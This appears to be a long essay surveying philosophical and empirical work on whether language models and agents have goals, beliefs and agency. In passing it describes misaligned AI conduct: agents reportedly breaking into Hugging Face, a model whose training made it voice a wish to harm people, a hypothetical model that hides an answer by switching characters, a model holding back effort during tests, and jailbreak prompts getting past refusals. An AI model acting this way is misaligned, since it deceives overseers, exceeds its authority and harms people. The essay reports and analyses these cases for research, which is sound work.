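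### A chess manual, a villain and a weather report

Suppose one base model receives the openings of three documents.

Suppose a language model is continuing a chess manual from a position in which White can force mate, and it writes White's best move. In the game the manual depicts, White has the goal of winning. But the model then writes Black's best defence, so it does not have the goal of winning as White. If the text it was continuing had come from a collection of beginners' blunders, a good predictor would have written a losing move.

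Suppose a language model is continuing a story in which a villain explains how he will flood a city. If someone adds a line saying that guards are watching the dam, his plan will probably change, perhaps to include a bribe. This resembles the adaptation that Kenton and colleagues require of an agent, but the villain's plan adapts while the model's rule for continuing text stays the same. Nor does all of the text serve the villain's goal. Stories like this usually end in his defeat, so the model may bring in the hero on the next line.

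The weather report forecasts rain that will clear by evening, and the rain has no goal. A reader might think the implied forecaster wants to inform people, but a table of temperatures wouldn't even have an implied forecaster.

Accurate prediction is the only candidate for a goal that all three cases share. It is the training objective, but the CoinRun network showed that a network's training objective doesn't determine its goal. By the test of Kenton and colleagues, this goal belongs to the model and its training process together, not to the frozen weights alone.

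It may seem that the villain has no goal either and the text only describes one. Whether he has a goal matters little if he exists only on paper, but it matters more if the surrounding software can send the emails he writes.

### Role-play without a player

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) applies Janus's distinction to chatbots. A developer can turn a base model into a chatbot by placing a hidden script before the user's words. The script introduces a helpful assistant and includes sample dialogue, so the most likely continuation is what such an assistant would write. On this account, the chatbot plays a role, and the underlying simulator has no beliefs or goals of its own and no true self that a clever prompt could uncover.

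They compare the chatbot to an improviser who hasn't settled on a character in advance. In an idealised form, the next-token probabilities are a mixture

P(next | text) = Σ P(*c* | text) P(next | text, *c*)

where *c* runs over the characters that fit the text so far. Each new line makes some characters more likely and others less. Shanahan and colleagues don't claim that the network represents these characters internally.

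Their example is the game of twenty questions, with the chatbot "thinking of" an object. Suppose its answers so far fit a cat, a dog, a horse and a whale equally well. If the user asks whether the object lives in the sea, the chatbot will answer "no" three times out of four, which rules out the whale. If the user then gives up, the chatbot may name the cat, but if the user regenerates that reply, it may name the dog. A person who had chosen an object would name the same one both times.

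Shanahan and colleagues point out that the chatbot could commit itself to an object by writing it in a hidden monologue. Many current systems do write hidden reasoning, but in some of them the software around the model discards it between turns. Whether a system has an object in mind can therefore depend on that software.

Shanahan and colleagues also use the idea of role-play to predict how a chatbot's false answers will vary. They expect a chatbot that is making things up to give very different answers when the user regenerates a reply, while one playing an honest but misinformed person should keep giving the same wrong answer. A chatbot playing a liar should adjust its falsehoods to what the listener knows. For example, a dishonest car dealer would lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. These tests identify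 the role the chatbot is playing but don't establish whether anything has the dealer's intentions.

Researchers disagree about that question partly because they use the word "roleplay" for different theories. Dung and Thormann (2026) find that people use it in many potentially contradictory ways to explain what language models do. *Fictionalism about Personas*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, distinguishes three positions. Realists think that a model playing a character has that character's mental states, simulationists think that it simulates the character, and fictionalists think that it produces a fictional character, as a novelist does. The paper defends fictionalism about the assistant, arguing that realism can't explain how training would create the mental states.

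### What a user is talking to

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher Chalmers postpones the question of whether these systems have real minds. He calls them quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system has a quasi-belief if interpreting it as having that belief makes sense of its behaviour. This is Dennett's criterion for belief, but without the claim that meeting it amounts to believing. Chalmers accepts that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since a robot vacuum with a map has them too.

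Chalmers then asks which thing has them. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, goes through the candidates. The weights are numbers and compute nothing until a machine runs them. A particular machine is a poor candidate because it serves many users at once, and the company may move a conversation to another machine between messages. It can't be one model running across several machines either, because a company can switch models during a conversation without seeming to replace the thing the user is talking to. Chalmers settles on the thread, a series of processing steps in which each step receives the conversation so far from the one before.

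Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, concludes instead from the same facts that a character whose lines may come from several models is not a single lasting thing with a mind, and that users project one onto it. Keeling and Street (2026) argue against him in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. Distributed processing alone does seem too weak a reason to deny that the character is a single lasting thing, since a shop's website may spread a customer's basket over many machines and it is still one basket. But being one basket doesn't show that it has beliefs, and a thread could likewise last throughout a conversation without having a mind.

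Congdon objects that threads are less unified than they look. Software could alternate between two companies' models from one token to the next, and he expects the reply would still make sense, though he hasn't tried it. He also points out that an instruction to play a villain instantly reverses a chatbot's quasi-beliefs. To him, this suggests that they are more like predictions about the context than psychological states, and he prefers to say that models "predict" and "steer".

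The reversal is a good reason not to attribute the villain's beliefs to the weights. It is a weaker reason not to attribute them to the villain, whose outlook may be quite stable throughout the scene. The thread is also distinct from the character, since a single thread can contain a villain and a hero with opposite goals, and the same assistant character appears in millions of threads.

*The Artificial Self*, which examines how AI systems form identities, argues that there are many coherent ways to draw an AI's boundary. Choosing among them matters less if we can attribute, for example, goals to one unit and understanding to another.

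| Unit | What it is natural to attribute to it | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Information and tendencies found in every conversation | They can't act alone, and they support characters with opposite goals |
| One conversation | Memory of what the participants have written | It may contain several characters |
| The character | Goals and beliefs that explain its words | A new prompt can end it, and it can act only through software |
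| The model with its software | Actions, such as sending an email | Changing the software changes its abilities |

Under this division, "it knows chess", "it wants to flood the city" and "it sent the email" can all be true even if "it" doesn't refer to the same thing in all three.

### An ideal that real networks approximate

Janus's definition describes what prediction training aims for. A real network may fall short, or may reach good predictions by other means.

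Prediction can also require more than imitation. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, such as "2021 = 43 × 47". The person who made the list only had to multiply, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor 2021 to predict what comes next. For much larger primes, no known method of factoring is practical on ordinary computers. The model could not predict the factors by reproducing the process behind the text, which is what the word "simulator" suggests it does.

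Defenders of the term "simulator" reply that it refers only to the text, which the model extends one token at a time, whatever happens inside it. That answers the objection, but the term then describes little about the model's mechanism. Block's machine also extends a conversation with Aunt Bertha's replies, so it would be a simulator in much the same sense. Finding out whether a model represents the villain's plan still requires probes and edits like those used on the Sokoban and Othello networks.

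### After training on feedback

Almost nobody now talks to a base model. Developers first post-train the model, adjusting its weights to favour replies that people or other models rate highly, or that solve a task. This removes Janus's main reason for rejecting the word "agent". In reinforcement learning, the model generates the text itself and its reward can depend on what that text achieves, so training can favour replies for their consequences. Shanahan and colleagues had already warned that the distinction between simulator and character might start to break down.

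A mathematical result suggests how the older picture might survive. Developers often include a penalty for moving away from the base model. If π₀(*x*) is the base model's probability of reply *x*, *r*(*x*) is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty, the best possible policy is

π(*x*) ∝ π₀(*x*) exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

With β = 1, the formula works like Bayes' rule: the base model updates its predictions on one piece of evidence about what sort of text it is in. If a helpful reply starts with a probability of 10% and earns one more point of reward than the alternative, its probability rises to 23%. With β = 0.1, the same evidence in effect counts ten times, and the probability rises to 99.96%. Developers have used values as low as 0.001, and they stop training well before the model reaches the optimum, so the formula is weak evidence that a trained assistant is still a simulator.

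Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, defend a version of the older picture for current models. They propose that prediction training teaches a model many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Some of their best evidence comes from models that other researchers trained to write insecure code. These models also began to express a wish to harm people, as if training had selected a malicious character. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, presumably because writing it on request doesn't suggest malice.

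But post-training also changes what the model writes for other speakers. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between a probability problem and a program for poisoning a city's water. The model continued the message with "heads", which meant the probability problem, 88% of the time, and with "tails" 1% of the time. Over 50 versions of the test, it consistently favoured the outcome the Assistant would prefer, while the base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal chances.

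A neutral rule for continuing text should not favor one result of a user's coin flip over the other. Marks and colleagues offer several explanations for the model's tendency to do so. The model itself may have acquired preferences, or the Assistant's traits may have spread to everything the model writes. They don't think the evidence is enough to choose between these, but on either explanation the tendency is no longer confined to one character.

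They also describe how a system could deceive people even if none of its characters is deceptive. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write as Bob when those Olympics come up and as Alice otherwise. Neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know about the event and the model never answers the question as Alice. If anything has the goal of hiding the answer, it is the mechanism that switches between them, or the larger system that contains it.

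Marks and colleagues' intuition is that their account did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. But they expect that much more post-training would give goals that don't belong to any character more opportunity to form.

### What kind of category "simulator" is

Janus calls any model trained to predict data a "simulator", whatever its network type and whether the data are text, images or game states. The category therefore depends on how a model was trained. It suits base models well, and for them it shows that "agent", "oracle" and "genie" describe the process that a prompt and some software start, since the weights are the same whether the model writes as the villain or the forecaster.

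However, not every such label should be moved from the model to the character. "Claude prefers harmless tasks" could describe the Assistant in one conversation, or a tendency of the weights that appears whichever character the model is writing. The coin test distinguishes the two, and its results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 favour the second reading.

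## Language-model agents: testing for goals by behaviour and by internal states

A language model becomes an agent when the software around it, called the harness, repeatedly describes the current situation in a prompt and carries out the action the model names in reply, until the task ends. The prompt usually states a goal. When the agent falls short of that goal, the cause may be a lack of ability, a lack of effort or a competing goal, and its actions may not reveal which.

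Philosophers who ask whether language models have minds often examine both their internal representations and their dispositions to act, as Goldstein and Levinstein do in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, collected both kinds of evidence about one agent doing one task.

### A grid written as text

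The agent ran on GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model whose weights are public. It had to reach a goal square on a walled grid in as few steps as possible. The prompt showed the whole grid, with one symbol for each square, and the model answered with up, down, left or right. The researchers had also tried hiding parts of the grid until the agent came near them, but even GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, kept going back into known dead ends. With the whole grid visible, a wrong move can't be due to the agent forgetting what it has explored.

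The grids were between 7 and 15 squares wide and ranged from having no interior walls to being full mazes. The researchers generated ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the agent ten times on each grid. They used A\*, a standard search algorithm, to find the shortest routes, and counted a move as optimal if it was the first step of a shortest route.

The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on grids without inner walls to 66.6% in mazes. An agent that is trying to reach the goal but finds long, winding routes hard would produce this pattern.

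Arghal and colleagues then reflected, rotated and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to success or accuracy, and they conclude that the agent responds to the task and not to incidental features of the layout. But comparing overall performance may miss a habit such as moving right. If the starts and goals are spread evenly over the grids, this habit will help on about as many grids as it harms, both before and after the grids are reflected.

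### A key that opens nothing

In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to fetch a key first. It reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, which now had no use. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. On grids with two equally short routes, one of which passed over a useless key, the agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% on the same grids without a key.

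Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the goal in the prompt. The prompt may also be partly responsible, because it explains at some length how to pick up keys and open doors, even when there is no door. Either way, collecting keys doesn't look like a strong second goal, since the agent ignored the useless key in 83% of runs without a door. The two-route result is harder to interpret without knowing how often the agent would take the same route if the key were absent.

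### Decoding a map from the model's activity

The researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before and just after it reasoned. They trained a probe to use this activity and a square's coordinates to classify the square as agent, goal, wall or open, with a further label for positions outside a small grid. Running the probe on every square produces a map of what the model apparently represents.

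A probe with one hidden layer classified around 70% of squares correctly. It found nearly all the goals, but it also labelled several neighbouring squares as the goal. The square it scored as most likely to be the goal was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. The probe was much less accurate about walls.

A linear probe classified only 39.1% of squares correctly on 11-by-11 grids, while the other probe reached 75.7%. Arghal and colleagues take this to suggest that the model encodes the grid non-linearly, but the linear probe's design is enough to explain the low score. The probe adds a contribution from the activity to a contribution from the coordinates, so it can't express the rule "this is the goal if its coordinates match the ones in the activity", which depends on the combination of the two. It would fail to locate the goal even if the model stored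 the goal's position in the simplest possible form.

The decoded map also differs from the Othello network's board, which that network worked out from moves alone. GPT-OSS-20B was given the grid in its prompt, so the probe shows only that some of this information was still present later in the text.

### Wrong moves that fit the decoded map

The map is more useful for interpreting mistakes. Suppose the goal is three squares above the agent on an open grid, but the decoded map puts it three squares up and one to the left. If the agent moves left, it wastes a step on the real grid, but the move is optimal on the map. An observer who saw only the real grid might treat the move as evidence that the agent was not pursuing the goal, even though the move was sensible given where the agent took the goal to be.

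Arghal and colleagues found that, averaged over grid sizes, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the decoded map. They infer that inaccurate representations, not a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

Some of this agreement is probably luck. Two of the four moves are often optimal on an open grid, so some wrong moves would be optimal even on an unrelated map. Agreement was highest on grids with few walls, at 88.4%, and lowest in mazes, at 37.4%. Conversely, moves that were wrong on the decoded map were usually right on the real grid (61% to 87% of the time, depending on grid size). Overall, 82.5% of moves were optimal on the map and about 87% on the real grid, so the agent's supposed beliefs predicted its actions slightly less well than the real grid did. The model can look back at the grid in its prompt while it reasons,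 so it may act on information that the probe didn't find.

The agent's moves matched the map better when the researchers allowed for uncertainty by considering several likely positions for the agent and the goal. More of the moves then fitted the map than fitted the real grid. But each extra position can make more moves count as optimal, so the match would improve somewhat even if the extra positions were wrong.

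### Decoding plans and changing the activity

The team also trained decoders to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once. The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time from activity before reasoning and 66.5% of the time from activity after it. Predicting all of the next five moves correctly worked slightly better from the earlier activity, but succeeded only 7.3% of the time. The map probe's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it. The researchers interpret these results to mean that reasoning replaces broad information about the grid with information about the next move.

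The decoder got five moves right 7.3% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing. However, a decoder that had learned only that routes often continue in a straight line would also do much better than random guessing. The evidence for long plans is far weaker here than in the Sokoban network.

To test whether the agent uses the decoded information, the researchers copied in activity from a run in which the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Copying activity at one layer at a time never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying it at every layer did change the move, but only at the grid symbols or just before the answer. This result is less informative, because replacing all the activity at the grid symbols is nearly the same as giving the model a different grid.

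For this agent, the behavioural evidence is stronger than the internal evidence. The agent usually heads for the goal, and some of its mistakes make sense given the decoded map, but nobody has shown that the map controls its moves. The experiments also leave the most interesting behaviour unexplained, because the probes had no label for a key. Finding out whether the model represents the useless key as something to reach would require training a new probe.

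Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for reading beliefs and desires from internal states are too fragile, and that researchers should ground them in behaviour. The failed single-layer edits support their worry about fragility, but don't show that researchers can do without internal evidence. Behaviour alone could not have suggested that a wrong move was correct according to the agent's internal map.

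### Lack of ability and lack of effort

Another way to interpret failure is to measure what the agent is able to do. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use the resources and abilities it has to achieve a given goal. Their score is

GD = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

where *R* is the model's average result, *R*₀ is the average result of acting at random, and *R*\* is what the model would achieve by making full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than chance.

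In one of their tasks, the model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure a block as often as it likes, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%, so a careful builder averages several measurements. To estimate *R*\*, the researchers first ask the model only to find the height of one block, and record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 builds, adding errors of this size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seem tallest.

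Suppose the blocks are 10, 9 and 8 cm tall. The possible two-block towers are 19, 18 and 17 cm, so random choice averages 18 cm. Model A measures carefully when measuring is its whole task, and the simulation predicts an average of 18.9 cm. When it has to build the tower, it measures each block only once and averages 18.45 cm, so its score is 0.45/0.9 = 0.5. Model B measures badly even when measuring is its whole task, so the simulation predicts an average of only 18.45 cm, which it achieves. Its score is 1. The two models build equally tall towers on average, but A fails to use an ability it has, while B does as well as it can.

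Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. All eight measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower anyway. The length of the text the model had to keep track of usually wasn't the problem. Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the same steps one by one in a single long conversation than when they managed the whole task themselves.

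In other tasks, the models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, or build the towers while the environment randomly changed some actions and inserted Wikipedia passages. GPT-4o could build a specified arrangement almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when it also had to choose the arrangement. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which is some evidence that the score measures a lasting trait. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, though not to the level its abilities allowed. These models are now well out of date, so the results are more useful for demonstrating the method than for describing current agents.

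The method assumes that a model does its best on short tasks. A model that held back equally on the measuring task and on the tower would score 1, because the researchers would mistake its lack of effort for a lack of ability. A low score is also ambiguous, because developers may have trained the model to keep its answers short, in which case it would be trading one goal against another. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to measure only directedness towards the goal in the prompt. Researchers also have to decide how to divide the task into abilities, so the score remains open to the objection that goals lie partly in the observer's model. The score does correct a weakness of maximum entropy goal-directedness, which can give a low score to a system that is trying hard but lacks the means to succeed.

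### Sixteen questions about one case

Both of these tests take the goal from the prompt and measure how well the agent pursues it. Interpretationism is a view about what it is to have beliefs and desires. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes a definition from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions "sufficiently well". This is close to Dennett's account. The system needs no particular internal state that corresponds to a belief. It doesn't need to be conscious either, as Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasise in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*

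Smolin and Wilder tested the part of the definition that concerns beliefs. They gave nine language models 500 cases in each of three areas, and asked whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment produced the higher average result. They used 16 separate prompts for every case. In three, they asked how likely the answer was to be yes, using different formats. In the other 13, they asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

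Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One version tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another says that missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person. The third offers a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not. At a probability *z*, the bet is worth

4*z* − (1 − *z*) = 5*z* − 1

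on average, which is positive when *z* is above 20%. A model that puts the probability at 15% and cares only about average results should therefore say no in all three versions. If the threshold is 10%, the matching bet gains 9 points, and it should say yes in all three.

The researchers then tried to explain all 16 answers to a case with a single number *z*, interpreted as the model's degree of belief. For each decision they fitted the formula

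log[*P*/(1 − *P*)] = α + β log[*z*/(1 − *z*)]

where *P* is the probability that the model says yes. The values α and β are the same for every case, and β has to be positive, so a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. Without restrictions like this, a single number could encode almost any behaviour, and calling it a belief would add nothing.

On new cases, they estimated *z* from the three probability answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers for each case instead of one made almost no difference. For the strongest models, the formula also predicted decisions in an area or format that the researchers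 had left out when fitting it.

Asking a strong model for a probability was a good way to measure *z*. That one answer gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the others combined. Weaker models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they needed to follow an equivalent rule, but this difference largely disappeared in the strongest model. The finding matters for evaluations of deception, because evaluators have to establish what a model believes before they can conclude that it lied.

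The researchers also looked at whether beliefs belong to the model or to a single conversation. They had two models start reasoning about the same case several times, then asked for a probability several times after each start. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which reasoning came before. Attributing beliefs to the weights alone would leave out this variation, so the problem of the unit affects beliefs as well as goals.

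The experiment covers only single decisions about yes-or-no facts, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. It provides even less evidence about goals, because the prompts supplied the costs and payoffs. It therefore shows that strong models can act on stated preferences, but not that they have their own. The definition also doesn't give a figure for "sufficiently well". A short program that calculated the risk of kidney disease from a patient's age and blood pressure, then applied the stated threshold, would be perfectly predictable in this way. An interpretationist can accept that such a program has a few simple beliefs, as Dennett does for the thermostat, but anyone who finds that absurd will want to add a condition.

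### Testing a network that uses no language

Most of the grid experiment would work on a network that doesn't process language. Comparing the network's moves with A\*, rotating the grid and adding a useless object require only a grid and a record of the moves. Probes require access to the network's activity, which researchers have for the Sokoban network but usually not for a commercial language model. The comparison before and after written reasoning requires text, although researchers did something roughly equivalent when they made the Sokoban network stay still for extra steps.

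A more serious difference is where the goal comes from. Arghal and colleagues could state the goal in the prompt and compare the agent's moves with it. A network trained on one task has no such instruction, so the researcher has to propose a goal. Using the training objective is risky, as the CoinRun network shows.

The formula of Everitt and colleagues applies to anything that gets a score, but *R*\* depends on testing each ability separately. A researcher can tell a language model to measure one block and do nothing else. To test the Sokoban network, the researcher would have to build levels that isolate an ability, such as a level with a single box, and this may be impossible for some abilities. The researcher also can't encourage the network, as they can a language model.

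Smolin and Wilder's method transfers least well. Their formula uses only choices, so it could be fitted to any system that accepts the costs and payoffs as input. But a network trained with one fixed set of rewards can't be offered a different bet and has no way to report a probability.

Outside the laboratory, investigators may have no optimal policy or separate test of ability to compare an agent's behaviour with. When METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face, it had to infer what they were trying to do from their actions, their written reasoning and their messages to one another. Of these, only actions would be available for a network without language. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect what produced an action, but it can reveal alternatives that the agent considered and didn't take. For example,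 a record of Gemini 1.5 Pro's five measurements would show that it measured each block once, but not that it had considered measuring them again.

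## The chatbot under philosophical accounts of agency

A language-model agent usually gets its goal from a prompt, and some philosophers would deny that such a system is an agent. Four accounts of agency are relevant here, and they are easiest to compare when applied to a single system.

The chatbot in this section is built on a transformer. Its developer trained the network to predict text, trained it further by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its replies, and then froze its weights. The chatbot replies when someone writes to it, and it has no tools.

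### Conditions drawn from living things

In *Transforming Agency* (2024), Xabier Barandiaran and Lola Almendros apply the 2009 conditions for minimal agency to ChatGPT. Barandiaran helped to write the conditions, which come from the study of living things. A bacterium swimming towards sugar, for example, meets them.

The first criterion is individuality. A bacterium is separate from its surroundings because it keeps building and repairing its own membrane. A language model is not the product of its own activity, and that activity doesn't directly affect it, because generating a reply doesn't change its weights. The conversation comes a little closer to meeting this criterion, because each reply becomes part of the input to the next. But replying helps keep the servers running only very indirectly, through subscriptions, while a bacterium stays alive by eating.

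An agent must also be the source of its interactions, a condition called interactional asymmetry. The bacterium drives its own swimming, although a current may also carry it along. The chatbot produces its own replies, but only after someone writes to it, and Barandiaran and Almendros count this condition as partly unmet. A developer could bring the chatbot closer to meeting it with a few lines of code that run the model every hour.

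The last condition, normativity, requires goals or norms that the system's behaviour can meet or fail to meet. Sugar is good for the bacterium because the bacterium falls apart without food. The chatbot's standards come from its developer's training objective and its user's requests, so on this account it has no norms of its own. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that the chatbot is not an agent and call it a linguistic automaton.

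In *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Wissuchek and Zschech (2025) start from the same 2009 list but reach nearly the opposite verdict. They merge it with another list to get interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity, and find that systems built on large models meet all four conditions more fully than other kinds of AI do. Their list leaves out individuality, the condition the chatbot most clearly fails. They also judge normativity by observable behaviour, so a goal can count even if a user set it. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the conditions for agency rather than about chatbots.

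The best objection to the stricter reading is that maintaining oneself is different from acting. A simple program could sell weather data, pay for its own server with the proceeds, and disappear if the money ran out. Its activity would keep it going, and some things would be good or bad for it, so it would meet the individuality and normativity criteria better than the chatbot does. It would also meet them better than a language-model agent that spent weeks breaking into computers on someone's instructions, even though the program only sells weather data.

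A defender can answer that the account is about having a stake in one's actions, which may matter for whether a system can be harmed. That answer is fair, but it makes the verdict much less useful for predicting what a system will do.

### Learning from the results of one's own actions

Patrick Butlin's account is easier for a machine to satisfy. He ties minimal agency to learning from the evaluated results of one's own actions. Leonard Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025) explains that Butlin's central idea is sensitivity to instrumental value, the value an outcome has because of what it makes possible later. Reinforcement learning produces this sensitivity because it trains a system to maximize total reward over a whole episode, so the system can learn to give up some reward now for more later. In ordinary supervised learning, the system's output doesn't change the next example,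 so there are no later consequences to learn about.

On this account, whether a system is an agent depends on how it was trained. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues learned to match Stockfish's estimates and never from the results of its own games, so it doesn't count as an agent, even though it plays at grandmaster level. Leela is a much better candidate because it learned from games against itself.

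The chatbot has had both kinds of training, but its own tokens became part of its next input only in reinforcement learning, where each reply was rated at the end.

Suppose that writing out the steps of a sum raises the chance of a right answer from 60% to 90%, and that a right answer earns one point. The first step earns nothing itself, but it leads to 0.3 more points on average, so training makes the model more likely to write it. The model has learned to produce something for the sake of what follows. On Butlin's account, the base model is not an agent, but the same network may become a minimal agent after further training.

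Even that depends on what counts as an action. If each token is an action, early tokens influence later inputs. If the whole reply is one action and the rating follows immediately, the reply influences no later input, and the training is closer to the supervised case. The case is clearer when developers train a model over many turns, or with tools whose results it must respond to.

The account's main difficulty is that it can classify two identical systems differently. Suppose a second developer trains a network only to imitate the chatbot's replies and, by an extraordinary coincidence, ends up with the same weights. The two networks would respond identically to every input, but only the original would have learned from the results of its own actions.

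A defender could compare this with biology. Many philosophers hold that a heart's function is to pump blood because of how hearts evolved, and that an identical lump of tissue formed by chance would have no function. This seems right as an account of what a system is for, but it is less convincing about what the system will do, since any prediction about one network holds for the other.

### Whether an optimiser can respond to norms

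Sarma's *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) sets a much higher standard for agency and argues that no chatbot of this kind can meet it.

1. Norms govern agents but not instruments. A witness has an obligation to tell the truth, while a recording of the same words can only be accurate or inaccurate.
2. For norms to govern a system, it must have some boundaries that it won't trade for any gain ("incommensurability"). It must also stop when it is about to cross one ("apophatic responsiveness").
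3. The alarm that stops it cannot be a further piece of reasoning. A faulty system can't reliably work out that it is faulty, and a second monitor would need a third to check it.
4. Reinforcement learning from human feedback compresses accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one score. Maximising that score then determines everything the system does.
5. One score makes every value tradeable. If accuracy is worth 100 points and pleasing the user can bring in 101, accuracy loses. A maximiser also never stops, because it simply moves on to the next best option.
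6. A chatbot trained this way therefore lacks both capacities. It is an instrument, and no increase in scale will change that.

Sarma connects the argument to familiar failures, such as models that agree with users' mistakes. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented and had assured them were real.

Step 4 is the weak point, because "optimisation" describes the training much better than the trained model. Training raises the score, but the finished chatbot normally doesn't calculate that score when it replies. Sarma treats picking the most likely token as maximisation, but that token need not be the one that would earn the most reward. If picking the most likely token counts as maximisation, then so does any procedure that ranks its options and takes the first, including one that ranks every forbidden option last.

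Sarma draws the same distinction for humans. One objection to the argument is that it would also rule out human agency, because evolution optimised humans for fitness. Sarma replies that evolution produced "adaptation-executors rather than fitness-maximizers", whose mechanisms work by their own logic. A trained network could be like that too. The CoinRun network ran past the coin that had been its only source of reward, so it wasn't maximising its reward in those levels. A network may learn to run an optimiser of its own, but researchers would have to discover whether it had, because this doesn't follow from how the network was trained.

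Sarma also concedes that any behaviour, even self-sacrifice, can be redescribed as optimisation, and that such redescriptions can't show what architecture a system has. This seems to apply to chatbots as much as to people.

Without step 4, whether trained networks can learn boundaries that hold under pressure remains an empirical question. Sarma has some evidence that they don't, since cleverly worded prompts have often got models to do things they were trained to refuse. But people also cross their own boundaries under enough pressure. Sarma says that people who do this have the capacity to stop and fail to use it. Sarma also holds that outside observation can show that a system lacks the alarm but can never prove that it has one. This makes it hard to test the claim that people and chatbots differ in kind.

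The two conditions may also be too easy to meet. An electric kettle's safety cut-out switches it off at a fixed temperature, without reasoning and regardless of any benefit of continuing to heat. Sarma compares the alarm to a watchdog timer, a device that resets a computer when its software hangs, but says that an agent's alarm must be part of the agent. The cut-out meets this requirement too, because it is part of the kettle. The natural reply, that the kettle has no norm of its own against overheating, relies on an account of what it takes for a system to have a norm, which the conditions were meant to provide.

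### Dung's five dimensions

Butlin and Sarma each look for a line that separates agents from everything else. Dung has a line too, a minimal degree of goal-directedness, but he thinks most of the interesting differences lie beyond it. He describes a system by its level on five dimensions:

- **Goal-directedness.** The system aims for certain states in many situations and keeps them up despite disturbances, so attributing goals to it helps to predict it. At a high level, it represents how valuable outcomes are and which actions lead to them, and chooses by expected value.
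- **Autonomy.** The system can start acting without someone prompting it. At a high level, it also relies more on what it has learned than on what its designer built in.
- **Efficacy.** The system affects the world without a person carrying out its suggestions. Efficacy is low if it acts only in a virtual environment or if people supervise and correct it.
- **Planning.** The system makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period, and has learned that some outcomes are useful as means to others.
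- **Intentionality.** The system acts for reasons. Having beliefs, together with being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them, is enough for this. Dung leaves open whether anything less would do.

Butlin argues that a reinforcement-learning system acts for reasons if it uses a model of its environment to choose actions. Dung disagrees and counts this only as high goal-directedness.

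In the table below, an asterisk marks a placing that Dung makes himself. The other placings apply his definitions and are not his.

| Dimension | Thermostat | Stockfish | Chatbot | Chatbot with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Minimal | At least minimal*; high, since it compares outcomes | Minimal* | At least minimal |
| Autonomy | Minimal | None, or minimal if an opponent's move isn't a prompt | None* | Minimal if its software can start it |
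| Efficacy | High | Low | None* | Low to high, depending on supervision |
| Planning | None | Unclear | Poor over long periods* | Better if it can keep notes |
| Intentionality | None | None | Unclear | Unclear |

Under Dung's rule for comparing whole profiles, one system has more agency than another if it is at least equal on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the chatbot with tools has more agency than the chatbot without them. The thermostat and the plain chatbot can't be ranked, because the thermostat is higher on autonomy and efficacy and the chatbot is higher on planning. The thermostat scores high on those two dimensions because it heats the room without anyone's help, but given the rest of its profile, this amounts to little agency.

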